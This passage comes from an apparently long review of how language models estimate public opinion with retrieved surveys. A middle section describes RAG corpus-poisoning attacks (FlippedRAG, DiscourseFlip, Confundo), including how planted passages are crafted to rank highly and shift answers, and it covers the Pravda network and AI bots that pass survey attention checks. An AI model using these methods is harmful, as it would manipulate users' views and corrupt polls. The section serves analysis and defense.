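In the middle column, the model answered in the role of someone with the person's demographics, without retrieved data. That role accounts for about two-thirds of the total improvement. Retrieval added 4.4 points on average and helped in every region. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, retrieval added 3.2 points, although the model did slightly better in Latin America with the demographic role alone.

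The number of summaries made little difference. GPT-4o mini averaged 60.8 percent with one summary, 62.0 with three, 61.7 with five and 60.7 with ten. Gemini also did best with three. Seo and colleagues explain that one summary gives too little variety, while larger numbers bring in less relevant people.

Even perfect retrieval might not add much more. In a separate test on held-out World Values Survey questions, Seo and colleagues replaced the demographics in the prompt with a summary of the same person's other answers. GPT-4o mini scored 68.9 percent with the summary, compared with 67.5 percent with the demographic role. If someone's own values predict their remaining answers only slightly better than their age, country and religion do, the values of three similar people probably won't do much better. Compressing 207 answers into one paragraph may also have discarded much of the useful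 information.

ValuesRAG scored about 50 percent in Latin America, roughly what random guessing would score with two possible answers. A better comparison would be always giving the country's majority answer, which would score 70 percent on a question that divides people 70 to 30. Seo and colleagues did not include this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy requires a language model.

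Holtdirk and colleagues tested a simple rule of this kind. They removed half of the answers to a survey question, filled them in by various methods, and measured how much each method distorted the link between that opinion and political ideology. When the gaps were random, using the most common answer among the ten most similar respondents gave a typical error of 0.043. The model gpt-oss-120b had an error of 0.036 with ten similar respondents as examples and 0.045 with none. Its advantage over the simple rule was larger when the gaps depended on ideology, with an error of 0.048 compared with 0.089 for the rule. But an established statistical method had errors of 0.038 when the gaps were random and 0.047 when they depended on ideology, and the language models needed hundreds to thousands of times more computing than the statistical methods.

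### Evi-DA: finding similar questions

A developer who wants a model to report public opinion needs an opinion distribution instead of a prediction for one person. Estimating it is the aim of Evi-DA, a method that Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-based Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models*, built around an index of survey questions. For each World Values Survey question and each country, the index stores the opinion distribution:

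p(v) = n(v) / n

Here n is the number of people in the country who answered the question and n(v) is the number who chose option v.

The index also describes the kind of person who chooses each option. It uses eight value scores developed by the political scientist Christian Welzel, which run from 0 to 1 and cover attitudes such as religious disbelief, support for gender equality and acceptance of private choices like divorce. If zᵢ is the list of person i's eight scores, the average profile of the people who chose option v is

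μ(v) = (1 / n(v)) × Σ zᵢ

where the sum covers everyone who chose v. The software converts each of the eight averages into a word: low if it is below 0.33, high if it is 0.67 or more, and medium in between. The eight words form the option's value signature. This is a coarse description, since averages of 0.35 and 0.65 both count as medium.

For a new question, the software uses cosine similarity to find the ten most closely related survey questions, then drops any that too few people in the country answered. The language model first assigns a value signature to each option of the new question, using the retrieved questions as examples. It then uses the signatures and the retrieved distributions to estimate the share of people who would choose each option.

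Suppose the new question is whether managers may message staff in the evening. The World Values Survey might not cover this, but it has questions about work, family and authority. The model would have to judge which options appeal to people who defer to authority, then use the response distributions for the related questions to estimate how many such people there are.

Retrieving up to ten questions improved the estimates considerably, and going beyond ten brought little more. Larger embedding models made almost no difference.

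### Jensen–Shannon divergence

To score the estimates, Pham and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the estimated and true shares for option i, and let mᵢ be their average, (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2. Then

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The result is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no option in common. Suppose a model estimates that 60 percent of people would say yes and 40 percent no, and the true split is 50 to 50. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45, so

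JSD = ½ [0.6 log₂(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.45)] + ½ [0.5 log₂(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.45)] ≈ 0.007

Some researchers instead report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which would be about 0.085 here. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the Jensen–Shannon function in the Python library SciPy returns the distance.

Pham and colleagues call their measure a divergence and mention base 2, but they print no formula, so their figures could be either divergences or square roots of divergences. Their best average on one set of questions was 0.16. That is as large an error as estimating 91 percent yes when the true figure is 50 percent if it is a divergence, or estimating 68 percent if it is a square root. They also say that a reduction of 0.1 often means moving 10 to 15 percentage points between options. That would fit a square root falling from 0.1 to zero, but the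 size of the movement depends on the starting point, so it doesn't establish which measure they used. Their figures are therefore safer for ranking methods than for judging whether an estimate is accurate enough to use.

### What Evi-DA's retrieval and training each achieved

Pham and colleagues tested Evi-DA with and without reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many answers and its weights change to favor those that earn a higher reward. They took questions from the World Values Survey, hid the results, and rewarded the model according to this formula:

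R = 0.25 × signature accuracy + 0.45 × (1 − JSD) + 0.15 × valid format in step one + 0.15 × valid format in step two

The full version of Evi-DA combines retrieval with retraining, which changes the model's weights. Only the untrained version tests retrieval without changing the model.

The first test set contained 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys. The second contained 200 questions that Pew and YouGov published in 2025, on subjects the World Values Survey hardly covers, such as music, food and technology. The table gives the average error across six open models.

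| Method | Pew questions | 2025 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model estimates the shares unaided | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| SurveyPilot | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Evi-DA, untrained | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Evi-DA with reinforcement learning | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Most of the improvement came without training. On the 2025 questions, untrained Evi-DA cut the error from 0.36 to 0.24, and reinforcement learning reduced it by only another 0.01 on average. The effect of training varied widely between models. It reduced Qwen3-32B's error from 0.23 to 0.16 but raised Llama3-8B's from 0.23 to 0.28. Pham and colleagues suggest that smaller models reason less well and assign less accurate value signatures.

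On the Pew questions, untrained Evi-DA only tied with Modular Pluralism, a method that averages the estimates of several models with different profiles and does not retrieve survey results. Modular Pluralism did better with four of the six models. Retrieval had a clear advantage only on the less familiar subjects of 2025.

The untrained version also includes the value signatures, so its score does not show the effect of retrieval alone. When Pham and colleagues removed the signatures and kept the retrieved survey results, the six models' errors on the 2025 questions averaged 0.34. (The paper prints an average of 0.40, which does not match its own columns.) Either figure is close to the models' unaided error of 0.36, and the survey results helped three models and hurt three. With signatures but no survey results, the average error was worse, at 0.44. It is unclear whether these reduced versions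 had any reinforcement learning, but the results suggest that models benefited little from related polls unless they also had a description of who chose each answer.

The benefit also varied by country. For Qwen3-32B on the 2025 questions, training reduced the error from 0.23 to 0.12 for the United States and from 0.43 to 0.31 for Vietnam.

### Why recent social media posts did worse than older surveys

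SurveyPilot is an earlier system by some of the same researchers. Pham, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SURVEYPILOT*, say it overcomes the knowledge cutoff by collecting real opinions from Reddit and X. It had access to the newest material of any method in the table, yet it did worse than Evi-DA, which relied on older survey data.

The system uses a language model to write search queries for a survey question. An algorithm keeps and recombines the sets of queries whose results overlap least. Google supplies matching pages from Reddit and X, and a reranker orders them. The system discards irrelevant pages and any published more than a year from the survey. A language model then extracts each opinion and matches it to an answer option. The share of opinions for each option becomes the estimate.

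In the original tests, on 40 questions from surveys conducted in late 2023 and 2024, SurveyPilot with Llama 3.3 70B had errors of 0.11 to 0.15. SurveyPilot's errors were much higher in the Evi-DA comparison, probably for several reasons. One is that these later tests used smaller models, which search less thoroughly. For a question about tipping, the 70B model wrote 21 queries and found 20,089 opinions, while an 8B model wrote three and found 1,113. But model size cannot explain the whole difference, because a 32B model had errors of 0.12 to 0.18 in the original tests and another 32B model had an error of 0.30 on the 2025 questions.

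To save time, Pham and colleagues also limited SurveyPilot to 1,000 opinions per question in the later tests. A higher limit would not have made the commenters representative of the public.

SurveyPilot writes queries to cover every answer option and keeps searching until it has at least 50 opinions for each. This prevents it from missing rare views but can make them look more common than they are. To protect privacy and comply with the platforms' terms of service, the system doesn't use people's nationality or age. It records the language of a post, but Spanish posts could come from Spain, Mexico or many other countries, and the later tests required estimates by country.

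Some of the bias in a social media sample can be corrected. Cerina and Duch (2026), in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, sampled social media accounts before the 2020 US presidential election and used a language model to infer each user's demographics and vote. They estimated opinion for each type of person and weighted the types by their shares of the population. This corrects for having too many young men in the sample, for example, but not for differences between young men who post about politics and those who don't.

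Other evidence suggests that survey answers and social media opinions differ. *MindVote* (Mao, 2026) tested 15 models on 3,918 polls from Reddit and Weibo and found that models fine-tuned on traditional surveys predicted the results less well than general-purpose models.

The age of opinion data may still matter, despite SurveyPilot's poor showing. Evi-DA's surveys had representative samples, and opinion on many of the test questions may not have changed. Where opinion had changed sharply, a recent but unrepresentative source might come closer to current opinion than a careful survey from 2018.

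### How to test whether retrieval updates an answer

Neither ValuesRAG nor Evi-DA tests an opinion that changed after the model's cutoff. Seo and colleagues deliberately chose test surveys from about the same years as wave 7. As that wave ages, their matching of people may also become less accurate, because a 27-year-old in 2026 would match someone who was 27 in 2018 and belongs to an older generation. Pham and colleagues used questions published in 2025, but a question can be new without the opinion it measures having changed. Their formula for the opinion distribution contains no date, and they cite a World Values Survey file that pools all rounds. If the index uses every round, its figure for a country averages answers from different decades.

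*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) comes closest to a live test. It compares five polls with estimates that models such as GPT-4o gave almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. All nine model configurations overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favorably, with a median estimate of about 60 percent, 10 to 15 points above the polls. Versions with internet access changed their answers more often but were not consistently more accurate. However, the prompts asked for a forecast of exit polls. The study also did not control what the searches returned, so a model that found no polls would look the same as one that found them but did not use them.

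A controlled test would need answers to an identically worded question from surveys before and after a model's training cutoff. The World Values Survey repeats most of its questions, as Liu and colleagues note, but its public data are too old for testing current models. One solution is to test an older model. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* does this without retrieval, comparing GPT-3.5-turbo, whose training data end in 2021, with annual surveys of security staff from 2017 to 2025. Another solution is to use newer surveys. Holtdirk and colleagues used German election surveys from 2021 and 2025, the second of which postdates the cutoff of gpt-oss-120b. They took their examples from the same survey as the missing answers, so they did not test updating, but their data could be used to do so.

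The experimenter would ask each question under five conditions:

| Survey data in the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Shows what the model estimates unaided |
| Related questions, older survey | Shows the effect of outdated data |
| Related questions, newer survey | Tests whether the model can infer a change |
| Same question, newer survey | Tests whether the model reports a figure it has |
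| Unrelated questions, newer survey | Shows whether any added data moves the answer |

A simple measure of updating is the fraction of the real change that appears in the model's answers:

U = (r₂ − r₁) / (g₂ − g₁)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the true shares in the older and newer surveys, and r₁ and r₂ are the model's estimates when given related questions from each. Suppose acceptance of evening messages fell from 60 to 35 percent, and the model's estimate fell from 58 to 43. Then U = −15/−25 = 0.6, so the estimate moved by 60 percent of the real change. The measure becomes unstable when the real change is small, so it is better to calculate it across many questions with large shifts. The experimenter should also check the final error, since a model could follow the whole change and still be 20 points too high both before and after it.

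Scoring only the most popular answer would miss many changes. Saha and colleagues assembled survey pairs, and in 68 percent of those where opinion shifted, the most popular answer was the same in both years. For example, the share of Bangladeshis who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1 percent in 1996 to 38.9 percent in 2018, but "very bad" remained the most popular answer. ValuesRAG's agree-or-disagree scoring could hide similar changes.

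The test also needs questions on which opinion stayed the same, because models can change their answers for no reason. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulated respondents with real people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. The people moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1 percent of cases, while several standard simulation methods using a Qwen model did so in 14.9 to 18.1 percent. Saha and colleagues' collection has 2,607 stable pairs and 2,218 with strong or very strong shifts, so it would supply both kinds of question for an older model.

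Finally, the experimenter should compare the model with software that copies the newest available figure. If a recent survey asked the same question, copying reproduces the survey's result exactly, so the model can at best do equally well. The model can do better only on questions that no recent survey has asked, so the condition with related questions from the newer survey is the most informative of the five.

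## Planted and AI-influenced material in the retrieved sources

A developer can choose fairly among the available sources and still retrieve documents that an outsider planted to change the model's answers. Security researchers call this corpus poisoning. Polls can also mislead if AI programs fill them in or if respondents take their opinions from a chatbot.

### Why outsiders can reach the corpus

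A planted document affects an answer only if the search software ranks it among the few items that go into the prompt and the model then relies on it. Whoever plants it doesn't need to change the model's weights or break into the developer's computers. The document can take effect with the first question that retrieves it.

The risk depends on how easily outsiders can add to the corpus. They cannot easily add to a fixed database built from World Values Survey files. A system such as SurveyPilot is more exposed because it collects opinions from Reddit and X, where anyone can post. Web search falls in between, because anyone can publish a page but the search engine may never rank it highly.

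A large corpus offers little protection against planted documents. If the software passes three items to the model, all three can be planted. When Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) enlarged the test corpus in *FlippedRAG* from 2,000 to 100,000 documents, their attack lost only a little of its effect.

They also argue that contested questions are harder to protect than factual ones. A model may reject a false name for a company's chief executive because it learned the right one in training, but no stored fact settles whether abortion should be legal. Recent poll results do have a correct value, but if the poll is newer than the knowledge cutoff, the weights contain nothing to check it against. A developer who tells a model to trust recent polls over its training also makes it easier for a fake recent poll to mislead the model.

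### Experiments on shifting a model's opinions

In the FlippedRAG attack, attackers take passages that already argue for one side of a question and alter them slightly so that the system's retrieval software ranks them higher. They learn what raises a passage's rank by querying the system and training an imitation of that software. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three open models, using 30 topics from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments for and against policies. With 3 to 10 altered passages per topic, between 9 and 17 of the 30 answers moved toward the attackers' side, depending on the model, the retrieval software and the direction of the attack. A move from opposed to neutral counted as a success. When the researchers put the same questions twice to a system without the altered passages, only two or three answers moved.

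An attacker who wants to influence a debate can't predict exactly what people will ask, so Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) targeted whole topics in *Topic-FlipRAG*, with up to 40 questions on each. They altered five passages per topic and scored each answer as 0 for opposed, 1 for neutral or 2 for supportive. The scores changed by about 0.5 on average, but they also changed by about 0.24 without any attack, so roughly half of the apparent effect was ordinary variation.

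The same researchers tested whether poisoned answers affect readers. They had 54 students question either a clean or a poisoned system about two topics and then rate their own views from 0 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favor). On whether people should become vegetarian, the average was 0.45 in the clean group and 0.61 in the group whose system favored vegetarianism. On whether humans should colonize space, it was 0.76 in the clean group and 0.59 in the group whose system argued against it. Because each group had 27 students, who rated their views only afterward, some of the difference between groups may have existed from the start.

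FlippedRAG's user study has a similar design and found gaps of 0.7 to 2.0 points on a seven-point scale across three topics. The largest gap was on medical aid in dying, where support averaged 4.70 in the control group and 2.66 among those who used the poisoned system.

*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads the attack over a network of related subjects. To convince people that AI stocks are a bubble, for example, an attacker could influence answers about Microsoft's share price or the dot-com crash instead of answers to the direct question. The researchers chose 40 topics with an average of 146 related questions each, and planted ten documents per topic. Between 12 and 33 percent of the answers moved toward the attackers' side. Several percentage points of that shift are probably noise, because older attacks whose documents almost never reached the model still appeared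 to shift about 5 percent of answers.

This team also ran a stronger user study, with 81 students in three groups. Two groups rated their views of Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James before and after using the system. Opinions stayed fairly stable in the group that used the clean system, while about 52 percent of the group that used the poisoned system moved toward the attackers' side. The third group used the poisoned system and looked for signs of manipulation. Only 22 percent identified Biden as the target, and 7 percent identified James. Many suspected manipulation but thought the target was something else. None of the user studies reports whether the changes lasted.

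### Whether the attacks would work in practice

Real systems usually divide documents into short chunks before indexing them, which can cut a planted passage in two. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier attacks looked strong because researchers had tested them without this step. In its tests on a system with chunks of 128 tokens (words or word fragments), FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG raised the share of negative answers to ProCon questions from 6 percent to at most 10 percent.

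Confundo is an attack that trains a small language model to write planted text that still works after the software splits it or the user rewords the question. It raised the share of negative answers from 6 to 60 percent, and the attackers did not need to query the target system.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older attacks. Hu and colleagues measured whether an answer sounded negative, while FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG are designed to change which side it takes, and a model can oppose a policy in neutral language. But the DiscourseFlip experiments measured stance, and Topic-FlipRAG still shifted only 5 to 13 percent of answers.

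None of these experiments planted a false poll. The closest is another test of Confundo, where attackers tried to make a system give a specific wrong answer to a factual question. One planted text of about 30 words per question succeeded 88 percent of the time on questions about the Harry Potter books. The rate stayed between 86 and 92 percent across the models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a more capable model didn't help much. If a false percentage works like any other false fact, planting one may be easier than changing the side a model takes.

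All four teams placed their documents directly in the corpus. An attacker on the open web would also have to get a page into a search engine's index and past its spam filters, so the success rates apply only to documents already in the corpus.

### Defenses

Some defenses try to remove planted documents before the search. A common filter measures perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Clumsy machine-made text tends to score high. The documents from FlippedRAG, Topic-FlipRAG and DiscourseFlip scored much like ordinary text, so the filter could not separate them. Spam detection worked little better. A setting strict enough to catch about half of FlippedRAG's documents would also have discarded 22 percent of the clean ones.

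Other defenses disrupt the search or change how the model uses the results. The table shows how much several of them reduced an attack's effect, measured by success rate for FlippedRAG and Confundo and by average shift in stance for DiscourseFlip. The Confundo figures come from the factual questions because Hu and colleagues did not test defenses against their opinion attack.

| Defense | Attack | Reduction in effect |
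|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | FlippedRAG | 37% |
| Paraphrasing the question | DiscourseFlip | 23% |
| Paraphrasing the question and the retrieved text | Confundo | 17% |
| Reranking the results | Confundo | 11% |
| Demoting documents that match the question but not the other results | DiscourseFlip | 28% |
| Answering from each passage separately, then combining the answers | FlippedRAG | 12% |
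| Instructing the model to stay neutral on the target topic | DiscourseFlip | 55% |

The first figure is uncertain. Chen and colleagues report a 63 percent success rate without paraphrasing, but elsewhere report 53 percent for what seems to be the same setup. The lower rate would make the reduction 25 percent.

Neutrality instructions worked best, but they protect only the topics the developer names. DiscourseFlip kept almost half of its effect because many of the questions it influenced were about other topics.

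RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately and then combines the answers, might work better for poll results than these figures suggest. It was designed for factual questions, where one planted passage contains one wrong answer and the other passages can outnumber it. An argument's slant is spread over many words, which remain when the system combines the answers. A false poll figure is a single fact, so genuine reports of the same poll could outnumber it if the search finds enough of them.

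A developer who needs only opinion data could restrict retrieval to files that known survey organizations publish. None of these studies tested this simpler option, which would exclude almost everything an outsider could plant, but also all news and public statements.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of corpus poisoning is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network probably aimed to influence AI models more than human readers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that this practice has become known as "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard,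 a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33 percent of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute that figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, used obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and did not separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that identified it as disinformation. For their own test, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

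Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that reputable media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few good sources, and see little evidence of deliberate manipulation. But data voids and deliberate manipulation can occur together. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, whether or not it is aiming at chatbots, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void on purpose. Their test, with only 13 questions, can't establish how often ordinary users see such claims.

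Later audits found higher rates, mostly on questions chosen to be difficult. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos analyzed 3,000 answers from five models in July 2026. About one answer in six supported or amplified claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organization under EU sanctions. Another 31 percent used the claims without mentioning their origin, and 52 percent rebutted them. One Mistral answer confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power plants and cited the foundation as its source.

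GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers and repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of them. GDI suggests that models exclude sites on a regularly updated list, although such a list would always lag behind new sites.

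The rates range from 5 to about 70 percent, and the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. For opinion data, the rate in data voids matters most, because developers turn to web searches for subjects that no recent survey covers, and good reporting on those subjects may also be scarce.

Language also matters, as it did in Carragher's data on state-controlled media. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6 percent of the answers in Russian, 9.8 percent of those in English and 4.0 percent of those in Latvian. The share did not rise before the election, which suggests that the gap came mainly from how the assistants search. These figures count citations, and an assistant can cite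 a source without repeating its claims.

### Poisoning the training data instead

The same planted page can also enter a future model's training data. This takes much longer, because the developer has to collect the page, keep it after filtering, train the model and release it. The page is also one of a vast number of training documents, whereas in a prompt it may be one of three.

Training makes the influence last longer. Deleting a page from a retrieval corpus ends its direct effect on later answers, but a model that has learned from the page keeps what it learned until someone changes the weights. Poisoned training data is also harder to find, because an answer from the weights comes with no record of the pages behind it. With retrieval, a search log records which pages the model received, and researchers have developed methods for tracing a suspicious answer back to the planted document.

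Tracing still has limits. Hu and colleagues showed that a web page can contain text that software collects but visitors don't see, so someone who opens a cited page may find nothing wrong with it. DiscourseFlip's documents are also hard to trace through user complaints, because most users in its study did not recognize the target.

### AI programs that answer surveys

Restricting retrieval to polls doesn't help if the polls contain fake respondents. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI program that completes online surveys as a person with a given age, education and background. It stores its earlier answers and adapts its writing to the person's education. The program passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of attention checks, the questions pollsters use to catch careless or automated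 respondents. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

A few fake respondents matter mainly when a result is close. If 50 of the 1,000 respondents in a poll are programs that all answer yes, and the real people are evenly divided, the poll will show 52.5 percent support. A larger sample with the same proportion of programs would be just as wrong.

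The programs can cause harm even without a political purpose. Online panels pay people to take surveys, so someone could run such a program for the money and let the model choose the answers, which would reflect its training. In the earlier example, 35 percent of adults accept evening work messages, but an older model answers yes with a probability of 0.7. If that model supplied a tenth of the responses, the poll would show 38.5 percent. A developer who retrieved the poll to correct the model's outdated view would be using data partly shaped by that view.

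Westwood's experiment shows that such programs can pass the checks, but it doesn't measure how many are taking surveys now. In-person surveys are much harder to fake this way, but they are slow and expensive, so the most recent opinion data will often come from online polls, which are the most exposed to these programs.

### When the model influences the opinions it retrieves

Even a poll of real people may partly reflect the influence of chatbots. If a model's answers influence opinion and the model later retrieves a poll that records the change, its earlier answers affect its new ones.

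A simple illustration shows how this could matter. Let s be the share of people who hold a view, and let m be the position that the model's answers convey, from 0 for complete rejection to 1 for complete endorsement. Suppose that in each round, opinion moves 2 percent of the distance toward that position:

new s = s + 0.02 × (m − s)

If 52 percent hold the view and the model endorses whatever the majority thinks, then m = 1. Support rises to 52.96 percent after one round. After n rounds, it is

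s = 1 − 0.48 × 0.98ⁿ

This gives about 61 percent after ten rounds and 83 percent after fifty. If the model reports the actual distribution instead, m = s, so the difference is zero and opinion doesn't move.

The illustration assumes that the model influences everyone equally, that nothing else changes opinion, and that every poll is accurate and reaches the model before the next round. The 2 percent is arbitrary. The user studies can't supply a better figure, because they measured students' views right after a few one-sided answers.

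Under these assumptions, small errors matter if the model endorses the majority view. Suppose that true support is 49 percent, but a planted document or a few fake respondents make it look like 51. The model endorses the view, and after one round true support is 50.02 percent. Because the view now has a real majority, the model will continue to endorse it even if all later polls are accurate. After ten rounds, support reaches 58 percent. Without the first error, the model would have endorsed the opposite view, and support would have fallen to 40 percent.

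Reporting the distribution is much less sensitive to such errors. If every report overstated support by two points, opinion would drift by only 0.4 points in ten rounds. But this assumes that people move toward the reported figure. If they tend to join whichever side they hear is ahead, even an accurate report of 52 percent would increase support.

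## Whether the model follows the opinion data it is given

Even an accurate poll is useful only if it changes the model's answer. Suppose a model would estimate on its own that 70 percent of adults accept evening work messages, but a new poll in its context puts the figure at 35 percent. The model can follow the poll and answer 35, ignore it and answer 70, or blend the two and answer something like 50. A blend is hard to notice because the answer has moved toward the poll's figure, even though no source contains the number the model gives.

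### When the context contradicts the weights

Researchers call this a context-memory conflict. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, distinguishes it from intra-memory conflict, in which contradictory versions of a fact in the training text leave the model uncertain. Opinion questions can involve both, because the training text includes arguments on every side and polls from different years, and a new poll may contradict most of them.

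Most experiments on these conflicts use simple facts. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed a false answer before each of 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. The models resisted more when they had answered the question before seeing the false statement, with Claude switching to the false answer in 85.1 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 84.0 percent.

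In that second setup, models also kept their own answers more often when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 84.6 percent of the false statements about obscure subjects but only 53.8 percent of those about well-known ones. Instructions also made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false statement in 6 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model.

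The wording of the supplied material also affects whether a model follows it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborates on it. The passage made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer, raising its probability by a median of 0.19. A developer might therefore get better results from a few sentences about a poll, including who conducted it and when, than from a bare percentage.

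These results may not carry over fully to opinions. A film usually has one director, whom the training text names consistently. Jeripity Venkata found that how often a fact appears in training predicted resistance, but suggests that the consistency of the training text may matter more for facts that change.

### Conflicts on contested questions

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested six models on questions with more than one acceptable answer, such as what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They identified the answer each model favored, then gave it a passage that supported a different one.

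Instructions to use or ignore the passage worked only partly. When GPT-5.2 was told to rely on its own knowledge, it gave its original answer 89.2 percent of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, but only 33.7 percent of the time if a plausible passage contradicted it. When it was told to rely on the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible contrary claim than if the passage agreed with its original answer. Telling the model to trust a supplied poll therefore doesn't guarantee that it will, especially if the result looks unlikely.

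Repeating a passage made models rely on it more, and their remaining errors tended to favor the answer that appeared most often in the context. If this also happens with polls, ten news articles about one poll could outweigh a single article about a better poll.

Tests with political questions give clearer evidence of blending. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) gave models 200 questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer, and retrieved one political document for each question. They scored the lean of the documents and of the answers from −1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative). The documents averaged −0.43.

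A weighted average is a simple way to describe the results:

answer lean = w × document lean + (1 − w) × unaided lean

Here w is the weight on the documents, from 0 if the model ignores them to 1 if it follows them completely. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Unaided lean | Lean with document | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.83 |
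| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Every model moved toward the documents, but by very different amounts. The larger Gemma model hardly moved. The weights are rough estimates because each comes from a single pair of measurements.

Kim and colleagues use a different formula:

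R = s × E + L + ε

In the formula, R is the lean of the answers with retrieval, E is the lean of the documents, L is the model's unaided lean, s is its sensitivity to the documents, and ε is whatever the other terms do not explain. In tests of retrieval software with 20 different leans, R rose linearly with E. The slope varied between models and was lower for politics than for a similar test on gender. But if s is positive and ε is small, the formula predicts that left-leaning documents would make any model's answers more liberal. The Llama and Mistral answers became less liberal, so ε has to be large, and the weighted average describes these figures more directly.

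A high w helps only if the documents are representative. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) warns that the more faithfully a model follows retrieved material on a controversial question, the more likely its answer is to repeat the mix of stances in that material. A model that closely follows a good poll will probably follow hand-picked polls just as closely.

Models may also react to new information differently from people. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added details about consequences, emotions or relationships to moral dilemmas. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested became more willing to break a moral rule, but the details that affected the models most differed from those that affected people most. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemma did not necessarily react as they did to the added details. Giving a model the news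 that changed public opinion may therefore not change its estimate of that opinion in the same way, so a poll taken after the news is safer evidence.

### Supplying five real opinion distributions

Liu and colleagues tested survey data in the prompt directly. They selected 144 opinion questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey and asked eight models to write down the percentage of people who would choose each option. They then calculated an alignment score between the model's distributions and those of a country:

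A = (1/|Q|) × Σ [1 − WD(D_M(q), D_c(q)) / (N − 1)]

The sum covers every question q in the set Q, |Q| is the number of questions, and N is the number of options for a question. D_M(q) is the model's distribution and D_c(q) is the country's. WD is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement that would turn one distribution into the other, counting each step between neighboring options as 1. Suppose a question has four options, and the distributions would match if 10 percent of people moved two steps. The distance is then 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the score is 1 − 0.2/3, or about 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

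Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this measure takes the order of the options into account, so mistaking "strongly agree" for "agree" counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for "strongly disagree".

The researchers compared three prompts. The first contained only the question and formatting instructions. The second added a persona, an instruction to answer as someone from a particular country. The third also added five real opinion distributions from that country as examples. They also translated each prompt into the country's language. The table gives the average score across the eight models.

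| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no help | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| English, persona | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| English, persona and five distributions | 0.860 | 0.858 |
| National language, no help | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| National language, persona | 0.859 | 0.877 |
| National language, persona and five distributions | 0.877 | 0.890 |

For China, the persona and the survey data each account for half of the improvement in English. On a four-option question, the rise from 0.812 to 0.860 means the average error per person fell from 0.56 to 0.42 of a step.

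For Germany, adding the survey data to the persona did not improve scores in English. Five of the eight models did worse with the data, including GPT-5, whose score fell from 0.913 to 0.898. The data helped when the whole prompt was in German.

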